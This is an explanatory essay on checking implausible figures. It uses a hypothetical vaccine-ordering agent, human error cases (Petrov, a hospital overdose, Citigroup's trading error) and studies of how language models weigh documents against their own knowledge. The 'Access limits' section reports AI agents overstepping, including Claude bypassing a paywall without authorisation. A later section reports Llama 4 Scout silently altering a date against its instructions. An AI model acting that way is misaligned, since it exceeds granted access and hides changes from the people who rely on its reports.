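On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow that validated warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The satellites reported an American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) give his reasoning as "nobody starts a war with just five missiles". They think high clouds over an American missile base had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors.

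Petrov compared how likely a real attack and a faulty sensor were to produce a report of five missiles. A real attack would probably have involved hundreds, whereas a faulty sensor could easily report a handful. The same test would have failed in June 1980, because the 2,020 missiles reported then were roughly what an all-out attack would look like, so the Americans needed their sensors to show that the number was wrong.

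Petrov also had reports from radar operators who had seen nothing, but these were weak evidence at first. The satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so even in a real attack the radars would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour. After that, their silence became better evidence of a false alarm with every minute. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalls his relief when nothing had happened after 23 minutes.

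Petrov's decision was less obvious than it can seem. Thirty years later he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and said he had never been sure. If those were the odds, an officer who reasoned as he did would have been wrong half the time. He also assumed that the United States would begin with a massive attack, but Soviet planners also worried about a strike aimed only at their leaders, which might have needed far fewer missiles.

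The popular story probably exaggerates how much depended on Petrov. The BBC describes retaliation as the Soviet protocol, but at least three levels of command were above his bunker, and Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack before answering it. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. A mistake by Petrov might therefore not have destroyed the world, though he couldn't have known that.

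Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent the American false alarms from leading to anything irreversible. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the officers might have gone further if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false warning or if relations had been more tense.

All these warnings were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have a perfect record. No real attack occurred, so we can't tell how often such an officer would have missed one. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored.

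### When nobody knows the costs

The costs in the vaccine example are invented, and a real health department would struggle to estimate the cost of a missed outbreak. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects to cost-based rules in general because the costs are usually unknown in practice. The probabilities are uncertain too. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed they were fully known, and later researchers found that his rule works poorly when the estimates are far off.

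However, rough estimates of the costs are often good enough. At a 4% chance of an outbreak, checking costs 9. Ignoring the figure would be better only if a missed outbreak cost less than 225, compared with an estimate of 5,000. Ordering at once would be better only if a needless order cost less than about 9, compared with an estimate of 300. The agent should therefore check even if either estimate is twenty times too high.

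People who can't say how bad a mistake would be can often say how likely a problem would have to be before they would act. That threshold gives the ratio between the harms of the two possible mistakes. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would agree to a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. The head of purchasing could similarly say how likely an outbreak would have to be before the city should order extra vaccine with no chance to check. An answer of 5% would mean that a missed outbreak is 19 times as bad as a needless order. In the vaccine example, it is about 17 times as bad.

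If people disagree about the ratio, the designer can test a range of ratios. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a program that refers suspicious samples to an expert, using thresholds from 5% to 30%. A 5% threshold means counting a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a 30% threshold means counting it as 2.3 times as bad. Over most of that range, the program did better than referring every sample or none.

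An agent can compare its options without probabilities by the most each could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. Tang and colleagues use this measure, called minimax regret, to value their missing facts. For the vaccine agent, the worst case is 300 for ordering at once, 5,000 for ignoring the figure and 201 for checking. The method is cautious, and an agent using it would check however unlikely an outbreak was.

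Rough figures aren't always enough to choose an action. At a 50% chance of an outbreak, checking is better than ordering at once only if a day's delay costs less than 298, and few health departments could say with confidence whether it costs 200 or 400. If the supplier offers the reservation, the agent doesn't need to know, because reserving and checking costs 31 if the delay costs 200 and 41 if it costs 400, less than any alternative in either case.

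## What counts as checking, and what should the agent report?

To check the figure of 4,120 before ordering, the vaccine agent could read the bulletin again, read ten news stories about it or ring a hospital. If a typist at the ministry added a zero, only the call to the hospital is likely to reveal the mistake.

### From the cheapest check to the dearest

Rereading the bulletin takes seconds, and the agent should look first at the unit, the period and the footnotes. If 4,120 is the total for the year so far, it is plausible in the tenth week, since ten weeks at about 400 cases a week come to 4,000. A footnote might explain that the ministry has begun to count suspected cases. Rereading can reveal a misreading or a change of definition, but not a misprint.

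The agent can next redo the sum from the table behind the headline, as with the regional counts that added up to 412. This tests the arithmetic but not the numbers that went into it. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case study from a medical malpractice insurer, describes a woman who entered a rehabilitation centre with an order for ten times the intended dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The centre's computer did not accept milligrams, so the admitting doctor converted the dose to micrograms. The conversion was correct but kept the tenfold error. The new order was for 625 micrograms instead of 62, and the patient died.

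Looking for a correction notice is almost as quick, but finding none means little in the first hour after a figure is published. Lyft corrected its extra zero soon after publication, but the journal that published the black plastic study took weeks.

Checking a figure against an independent source takes longer, because the agent has to find one and learn where its numbers come from. Before looking, the agent should work out what each explanation predicts. An outbreak should raise hospital admissions, while a misprint or a new definition should not. Admissions therefore can't help the agent tell a misprint from a new definition. The error may also be in the independent source, as it was when NASA checked its ozone readings against a South Pole station.

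Only the ministry knows what it meant to publish, though it may take a day to answer. The agent should ask something specific, such as whether 4,120 is the number of laboratory-confirmed cases for the week ending on Sunday. A press officer who only reads the number back from the same bulletin has not checked it. If the agent suspects tampering, it should use contact details it already had, because whoever altered the figure could have altered the phone number too.

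The head of purchasing probably knows less about the case count than the ministry does, but can decide how much risk the city should take. The agent should therefore ask the head of purchasing if the decision is still open after it has learned what it can. This order isn't strict, and with an hour left before a deadline, the agent should contact the ministry and the head of purchasing at the same time.

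### Ten news stories can be one source

Suppose ten news sites report 4,120 cases, all from the ministry's press release. All ten would print that number whether there was an outbreak or a typist added a zero. Because the stories are equally likely either way, by Bayes' rule the agent's estimate of the chance of an outbreak should stay at 4%.

Full wards at one hospital, by contrast, raised the chance from 4% to 27%. If a second, equally informative hospital with its own records also has full wards, the chance rises to 77%. But if the second report only repeats the first hospital's figures, the chance stays at 27%.

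The agent can judge whether two figures are independent by tracing each to its source and considering whether a single mistake could have produced both. Exact agreement is a warning sign, because a separate count of a real outbreak would rarely come to exactly 4,120. Everyone who cited the deworming estimate likewise relied on one faulty spreadsheet. A news story can still add evidence if the reporter did more than copy the release, for instance by talking to doctors on a crowded ward.

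### The overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013, a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco's hospital swallowed 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra when his doctor had meant him to have one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, and the blog Isegoria reprints long extracts.

The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms. Hospital policy required doctors to order by weight for children under 40 kilograms, so the resident, a doctor in training, ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram. The computer calculated a dose of 193 milligrams. The standard tablet contains 160, which is 17% less, and the pharmacist could not approve a difference of more than 5%. He texted the resident, asking her to reorder the dose as 160 milligrams. She typed 160 and clicked "Accept", but for a child of this weight the screen defaulted to milligrams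 per kilogram, so she had ordered 160 × 38.6 = 6,176 milligrams.

The resident took the number from the pharmacist and let the software supply the unit. The pharmacist then had to approve the new order, because the hospital did not let orders go straight from doctor to nurse, according to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, an excerpt from Wachter's book. He had just asked for 160 and presumably saw 160. The 5% rule didn't catch the error this time because it limited rounding, and 38½ tablets come within 0.3% of 6,176 milligrams.

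The order then went to a $7 million packaging robot. In a passage quoted on the blog Rough Type, the pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work because it was so accurate. In this case too, the robot packed exactly what the order specified.

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Then she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed the dose (39 pills, in GBH's rounded figure). Wachter explains in Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015) that she assumed any order that reached her had already passed through a robust safety system, and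 that the scan removed her remaining doubts. But the scan only compared the tablets with the order, so it would have confirmed any dose the resident had entered.

According to Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the patient's mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before his procedure, so even he had a reason not to object.

About six hours later the boy was numb all over. The senior resident on call came to examine him, looked at the record and noticed the dose. The boy later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

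Wachter attributes the nurse's decision to automation bias. O'Reilly's *The Nurse*, from the same book, defines this as placing too much faith in the information on our monitors. The systems around her were usually right, so her mistake was not foolish. But each approval made the order look safer, even though nobody after the resident had added any evidence about the dose. A chain of AI agents could fail in the same way if each one treats the previous agent's approval as a check.

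Comparing the order with the usual dose of one tablet would have caught the error, even with the crude fivefold limit that an earlier section applied to case counts. The hospital's 5% rule was far stricter, but it led two careful people to replace a harmless discrepancy with a dangerous one. Any corrected figure needs the same checks as the original.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later fined the firm £27.8 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

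The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. But the price feed was down, so the software had substituted −1 for the price, and the field showed the trader's own entry with a minus sign in front, −58,000,000. This was the number the trader expected to see. The trader didn't look at other fields on the same screen, which showed the correct total.

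A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader didn't read the whole list before overriding every warning that the software let traders override. Blocks that no trader could override stopped $248 billion of the order. Another box showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls suspended most of the rest, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares. One European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

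The trader discovered the mistake 11 minutes after placing the order, in a separate system that measured the firm's market exposure. The trader expected a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but found a negative one of $800 million, which was growing quickly. Unlike the field on the order screen, this system did not just repeat what the trader had typed.

Colleagues were also supposed to be watching. One desk, covering for a team on leave, received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them. Another team emailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. Nobody answered, and the team waited four hours before following up.

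### Alert fatigue

People who see too many unimportant warnings start to dismiss all of them, which is known as alert fatigue. MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015) quotes Wachter's figures for the San Francisco hospital, where doctors placed about 350,000 medication orders a month. Pharmacists received pop-up alerts on nearly half of them, or about four alerts a minute, day and night. Wachter told Healthcare Informatics that staff got two million alerts a month, which presumably includes those from bedside monitors.

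According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, the Citigroup order triggered 711 alerts. Of these, 65 were blocks, and the trader dismissed all 646 warnings together. The pharmacist in the digoxin case overrode a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum and did not call the doctor, although hospital policy required it. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that too many alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with the rest.

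Dismissing warnings is often a reasonable habit. If the head of purchasing gets 40 queries a day for 20 working days and only one of the 800 matters, approving them all unread is right 99.9% of the time. Organisations sometimes teach the habit. Senior doctors train residents to ignore alerts, according to MedCity News, and *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that Citigroup's screen may have trained its traders to click through warnings.

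People can also trust a warning too much. Isegoria's extracts describe a flight simulator study in which a light indicated an engine fire, although several other instruments suggested a false alarm. All 21 pilots who saw the light decided to shut down the healthy engine. Two thirds of them later remembered a second sign of fire that had never appeared.

Aircraft designers reduce the problem by ranking warnings and keeping them rare, so that well under 10% of flights have any alert. Alerts also need regular review. *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2021) describes a committee that assesses each proposed alert and starts monitoring it a month after its introduction. When markets became volatile in March 2020, Citigroup staff relaxed a control so that it suspended trading in a share after a price move of 15% instead of 5%. But nobody reviewed that limit until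 after the mistaken trade, more than two years later.

The vaccine agent's designer could keep a similar record of how many of the agent's queries led anyone to change an order. If almost none did, either the agent is asking too often or the person answering has stopped reading the queries.

### Warnings and blocks

A warning, which the regulators call a soft block, tells people about a problem but lets them continue, so it works only if somebody reads it. A hard block stops the action, and the person carrying it out can't override it. The system that Nasuhara and colleagues studied required a password to override a warning. This makes the warning harder to dismiss by reflex but still leaves the decision to the same person.

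A block has to apply to the right quantity. Citigroup's system blocked any single share order above $2 billion but had no block on the total, so 291 orders worth about $196 billion got through. The firm's New York desk had been using a block on the total since 2013, and its $4 billion limit would have stopped them all. In a patient-safety case published by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site, a nurse misread an order for 800 milligrams of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as 8,000. The correct dose needed four vials, but the nurse took 32 from three dispensing machines, and the patient died within minutes of the infusion. A limit on each machine might have helped, but a limit on the total for that patient would have been safer.

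The vaccine agent's ordering software could warn at twice the usual quantity and block at five times. The block would apply to the week's combined orders, so the agent couldn't get round it by splitting one. The software should enforce the block itself, because if it only sends the agent a message, the agent can explain the message away, as the nurse explained away the size of the dose.

Blocks can also reject correct figures. In a real outbreak, the block on large orders would stop the order the city needs, so someone has to be able to lift it quickly, including at weekends. That person should not be whoever placed the order, and should see the reason for the block next to the total.

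### Access limits

Needing to confirm a number doesn't give the agent a right to data that it may not otherwise see, even if hospital patients' records might be the quickest way to settle the question. If its login happens to open a database that the health department never meant it to use, it should leave the database alone. It also shouldn't bypass a payment page or borrow a colleague's password.

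Companies have recently reported agents overstepping while collecting public data. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no access to nonpublic information at the SEC (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). In October, Anthropic said that Claude had bypassed a payment barrier to obtain vote counts in Georgia (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation*, 2026).

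If the agent isn't allowed to open a record that would settle the matter, it can name the record and ask someone who is allowed to read it. A hospital manager, for example, can say whether admissions have risen without showing the agent any patient files. The agent may also need permission to contact outsiders, since a query to the ministry goes out in the city's name.

### What to report

Suppose the agent has made the cheap checks and the routine order is due at four o'clock. It could send the head of purchasing this report:

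> The agent needs a decision by 15:30 on whether this week's vaccine order should follow the ministry's case count. Table 1 of today's bulletin gives 4,120 new cases for last week, while the previous 104 bulletins gave between 310 and 490. The most likely explanation is an added zero (412 cases), but an outbreak or a change in what the ministry counts is possible. The table's unit, period and footnotes are the same as last week's. The ministry's website had no correction at 10:40, and the ministry has not yet answered an email sent at 10:45. The city hospital's admissions page shows 7 patients with the disease, within the usual range of 5 to 9. The vaccine order is on hold, and all other orders have gone out. If nobody replies by 15:30, the agent will place the usual vaccine order and contact the ministry again tomorrow morning.

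The decision comes first because a busy reader may see only the first few lines, as the trader saw only 18 of 711 warnings. The report gives the figure's location so that the reader can find it in seconds. The basis for the expected range matters as much as the range, since a reader who knows that the last outbreak was three years ago can see that two years of bulletins are too few to set it.

The report describes the explanations in words because a probability of 92% would look more exact than the guesses behind it. It gives the time and result of each check, including the one that has produced nothing so far. The agent should copy these from its log of actions, because if it reconstructed them afterwards it might make the same kind of mistake as the pilots who remembered a warning that never appeared.

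Citigroup's unanswered email is a good reason to state what will happen if nobody replies. The agent should choose that default by comparing expected losses. If the normal admissions have lowered the chance of an outbreak to about 0.5%, the usual order has an expected loss of about $25,000, against nearly $300,000 for ordering as if there were an outbreak. If the wards had been full, the chance would be 27% and the larger order would be the better default, provided the agent already had authority to place it, since silence does not count as approval. An agent without that authority should reserve the vaccine if its instructions allow this, and contact someone else.

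An agent should report related problems together. In an earlier Citigroup incident, in 2018, an exchange rejected both halves of a client's paired purchase and sale because they were too large. The PRA found that the monitoring system neither linked related orders nor ranked alerts by size. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it up and resubmitted part of it, but noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million. If the figure of 4,120 also affects the city's staffing plan and its order for syringes, the agent should send the head of purchasing one message about all three.

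### Silent corrections

If the ministry did mean 412, and the agent simply writes 412 in the city's file and orders for it, this week's order will be right. But the head of purchasing may also spot the extra zero in the bulletin and tell the staff to divide the city's figure by ten. They would then order for 41 cases. The ministry won't learn of its misprint from the agent, so other cities may go on using it. And anyone who later uses the city's file to judge how often the ministry makes mistakes will count one too few.

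The greatest danger comes the next time the ministry reports about 4,000 cases, because the count may be correct. An agent in the habit of removing zeros would record about 400, so the city's file would show an ordinary week during an outbreak, and its readers would have no reason to check the bulletin.

With better software, the pharmacist in the San Francisco case could have prepared the complete order, "160 milligrams in total, one tablet", for the resident to confirm. That would have kept the change from 193 milligrams visible without making her retype anything. Instead, he sent a text message asking her to enter the dose again, which gave her a chance to get it wrong. The case seems to support silent corrections, because the boy would have received one tablet if the pharmacist had quietly changed the dose himself. But the resident would not have seen that change.

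The vaccine agent can do the same by leaving 4,120 in the column for published figures and entering 412, with the date and its reasons, in a separate column for its own estimates. The head of purchasing can then approve an order based on 412. If the ministry confirms next week that 4,120 was right, the staff can see which orders to change.

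## Do language models believe the document or their own knowledge?

A language model that reads a document has two sources for its answer: the text and what it learned in training. A disagreement between them is called a context–memory conflict. The vaccine agent's problem is partly such a conflict, because its sense of how fast the disease can spread comes from training. Its expectation of about 400 cases a week, however, comes from old bulletins, which are also documents. An ideal reader would weigh each source by how likely it is to be wrong. To find out what models do instead, researchers mostly plant false statements in documents and ask models questions about them.

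### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, an early test that used numbers, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions without any document to learn what each would answer from memory. They then supplied a text containing either the correct answer or an altered one. For drug doses, Olympic records and news, they multiplied the true number by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10. They also shifted years by up to a century and changed names to varying degrees, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

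| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Over-trust was therefore roughly 7 to 15 times as common as false distrust. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in about three out of five cases.

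Models followed the document less often as its figure moved further from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 milligrams, and GPT-4o answered 20 without the document. GPT-4o repeated the document's number when it was 30 or 45, but still answered 20 when it was 3, 12 or 300. On a sports question, however, it repeated a speed-skating time that was about ten times too long. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed the document 30% less often than GPT-4o.

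Models also switched to the document's answer less often when they had given their own unaided answer a higher probability. Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the document, adjusts for the different scales, and keeps the answer with the higher adjusted confidence. It cut the rate at which GPT-4o followed wrong documents by about two thirds, but quadrupled the rate at which it rejected correct ones. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers planted far more errors than real documents contain, and a high error rate favours any method that distrusts documents.

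### When the document prevails

Those six models are now old, but newer ones don't seem much harder to persuade. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave five models 450 questions, mostly about who made a film or book, each with a one-sentence document naming the wrong person. In one version, the model got the document and the question. In another, it answered from memory before seeing the document. For 100 of the questions, the instructions also told the model which source to use. The table shows how often the answer followed the document.

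| Model | Document alone | After answering from memory | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. This instruction had the largest effect of any change in the experiment.

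How well known a fact was mattered mainly when the model had already given its answer in an earlier turn of the conversation. In that case, GPT-5.5 deferred to the document on 95% of the most obscure questions but on 71% of the most famous. Reminding it of its answer in the same message as the document left the rate at 98%.

Jeripity Venkata thinks such differences explain why earlier studies disagreed. In a 2021 study, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 study they followed the document about 96% of the time. The 2021 study only swapped one name for another, so the false name fitted badly with the rest of the passage. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

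The evidence is limited to one author's experiment, which contained no implausible numbers. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so a model that switched answers was often replacing one wrong answer with another. The result still matters for the vaccine agent, because a city that tells it to order whatever quantity the bulletin implies has given it something close to the document-only instruction. Having the agent record its expected range before it opens the bulletin might make it less likely to adopt 4,120, but would not necessarily make it better at telling a misprint from an outbreak.

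### Clinical trials of heroin and toasters

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested much stranger documents. They took 203 medical questions that experts had answered from clinical trials, and replaced the real treatment throughout the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, another medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as heroin or mustard gas. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 items. Nine models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or to answer "uncertain".

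The models chose "uncertain" more often when they had no trial reports to read. When they had the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatment, whether the substitute was a medicine or a poison. No model refused to answer. Telling the models to be sceptical produced more "uncertain" answers, but even then, replacing the real treatment with a false one raised the share of those answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Asking the models to act as experienced clinicians had no effect, and neither did greater size or extra training on medical text.

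The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the problem. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses showed no sign that anything was wrong. In other cases, the models explained the oddity away, as the nurse in San Francisco had done with the 38½ tablets. One model suggested that a SIM card might be some "flat, possibly absorbable" material. To track this change inside a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell real treatments from everyday objects by the model's internal activity. After about six mentions of a toaster in the trial reports, it classified "toaster" as a treatment.

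Mo and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible or dangerous evidence, and passed its warnings to two small models along with the reports. The models then mentioned the problem more often in their reasoning but still tended to follow the evidence. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that marking the errors in faulty tables made little difference to accuracy.

These results are less damning than they first appear, because the questions took forms such as "Given these studies, is the outcome higher, lower, or the same?", and a model that reports what the studies found has arguably answered correctly. The missing warning is more worrying, because models that could answer in their own words could have included one and still answered confidently without it.

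It is also puzzling that absurdity helped models reject false information in ClashEval but hardly helped them here. One possible reason is that a model asked for a dose of olanzapine remembers a specific number it can compare with the document, but it remembers no trial result for a toaster. The vaccine agent also has no remembered figure to compare, since no model learned last week's case count in training.

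### Governments, newspapers and users

The vaccine agent's figure comes from a ministry, which may matter as much as the figure's size. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) two tables about a fictional person, company or event that differed in one value. They then attributed each table to a made-up source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first across all the models.

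Repetition could reverse that preference. When the researchers printed the social media user's table twice, with the same username on both copies, every model favoured it over the government's. The repeated copy shifted the answer probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. Listing two different users above a single copy shifted them by only 6 points, so repeated text affected the models far more than the number of people who agreed. An instruction to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the preference for the government's table. An agent that collects ten news stories copied from one press release could easily give those stories too much weight.

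Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one source as more credible but significantly favoured the other when answering. Schuster and colleagues chose values that were equally plausible, and most altered numbers were close to the originals, so the experiment can't show whether a ministry's name would lead a model to accept an absurd figure.

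Agents also hear from users, who may contradict the document. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of user and document claims on models' answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. It tested 27 models on two sets of questions, and in 39 of the 54 combinations a claim attributed to a document had more influence than one attributed to the user. Further training to turn raw models into assistants strengthened this preference, and Llama models switched from favouring users to favouring documents. The difference in influence almost disappeared when the claims were worded more naturally to fit the question.

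Most of the models accepted outside claims too readily from either source. On average, they replaced a wrong answer of their own with a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the source and the questions, but kept a correct answer when given a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. Li and colleagues improved resistance by training on a mixture of true and false claims, but this also lowered acceptance of correct claims. Qwen3 8B, for example, went from resisting 18% of wrong claims to resisting 67%, while its acceptance of correct ones fell from 92% to 65%.

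### Does disbelief cause mistakes in reporting?

An agent often has to copy figures into a report without judging them, but a model might garble data that contradict its training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested nine open-weight models for this effect. They gave the models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events, and asked them to put the facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some had true entries swapped for false ones, and some used invented names. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the list.

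The average was 4.49 for true lists and 4.44 for false ones. The output language mattered far more. English sentences averaged 4.87, while those in Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers, averaged 3.46. Telling the models to treat the lists as authoritative and to avoid corrections or disclaimers did not help.

A different judge could have changed the conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less with human ratings, put the penalty for false lists at 0.177. Kimi K3 itself rated true sentences slightly more favorably than the human raters did, so even the smaller difference may come partly from the judge.

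The test of disbelief was rather weak, because the models often failed to identify false lists. When they had to sort the lists into true, false and invented, even the best model was right only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the large models were also about as faithful to lists they had classified as false as they were to the others, which makes the small effect more convincing.

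A few mistakes did come from a conflict between the document and the model's memory. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout silently changed this to 1620, the real date, although its instructions were to keep every value exactly. Writing 412 in place of 4,120 is the same kind of correction.

### True figures from after the training date

For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia, the maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. The growth rate implies about $57 billion for the earlier quarter, so a model whose training data ended in late 2025 would see a doubling. To a model with much older data, the figure could look like a misplaced decimal point. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) contains enough detail for a quick test. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion,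 which is 93% of the total, as the article states. A slip in the total alone would have broken that relationship. (The article repeats the company's own figures, so it isn't an independent source.)

Models have rejected facts much easier to check than a company's revenue. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy received early access to Google's Gemini 3, which would not accept that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that the model had no internet connection at first. Gemini accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only after it gained access to current information. It then wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

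*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes an earlier Google model whose reasoning attributed correct 2025 dates to a fault in the computer's clock. When the user objected, the model apologised and then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

A model can also disbelieve a document without this showing in the finished work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of its reasoning showed that the model treated the true reports as "a purely fictional scenario" but edited them anyway. An agent that mistook a real bulletin for fiction might take too little care in placing the order for 4,120 cases.

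Access to web search doesn't always prevent these mistakes. Marcus recounts that ChatGPT and Perplexity both got the capture of Maduro wrong when *Wired* asked about it, even though Perplexity advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes *Wired* as saying it used the free, default versions of the chatbots, as most people do. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) points out that such products can in theory answer questions about current news but may not be optimised for it.

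Neither a developer's stated cutoff date nor a model's own account is a safe guide to whether the model should have heard of something. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared what models knew about dated facts with what they claimed to know. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know facts up to early 2023, and its developer gives the cutoff as December 2023. Two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but answered only 36% to 37% correctly, when guessing would have given 27%. Frontier models knew more than they claimed.

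A model may not have one consistent estimate of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics, where answering PyeongChang implies a year between 2018 and 2021. No model gave answers that all implied the same year. Older models tend to do worse on facts that change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six small models, and the one with the earliest cutoff gave the most outdated and invented answers.

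None of these studies measured how often a current model rejects a true official figure because it looks absurd. ClashEval offers some reassurance, since its models rarely rejected a correct document. On questions about news from March 2024, GPT-4o answered 9% correctly from memory and 97% when given the article. But most of the figures it was asked about were presumably unremarkable. The refusals described above don't answer the question either, because Gemini 3 was offline at first and *Wired* asked about Maduro without supplying a document. An agent given an official document is probably more likely to accept a wrong figure than to reject a right one, though the evidence comes mostly from figures that were false.

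The document can also be the outdated source. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about old documents that override a model's correct answers. An agent should therefore compare the document's date with today's date, read from its computer rather than from memory, before deciding which source is probably outdated.

### Should a model repeat a figure it has reason to doubt?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do by default, and therefore about what counts as a mistake. Kochelka and colleagues mark any departure from the supplied data as an error, even when the model has replaced a false date with the true one. Wu and colleagues think models should not blindly repeat what a document says. Mo and colleagues accept that following the document is usually desirable, but would like models to question improbable evidence as a healthcare provider would, though they don't claim to know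 exactly when a model should do so.

Users have good reasons to want an agent to report a document's figures faithfully. The head of purchasing may ask for the bulletin's figure because she suspects a misprint, and an agent that answered 412 would hide it. The document is also often newer than the model. A model that changed Nvidia's revenue to match its training data would introduce an error into an accurate report, and a reader without the original could not detect it.

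Faithfulness to the source is a weaker defence when the reader wants advice. A patient who asks whether a treatment works is likely to act on the answer, and may not have read the trials or know that the model only summarised them. A doctor who told a patient about a trial in which heroin did well, without commenting on the result, would be failing at the job.

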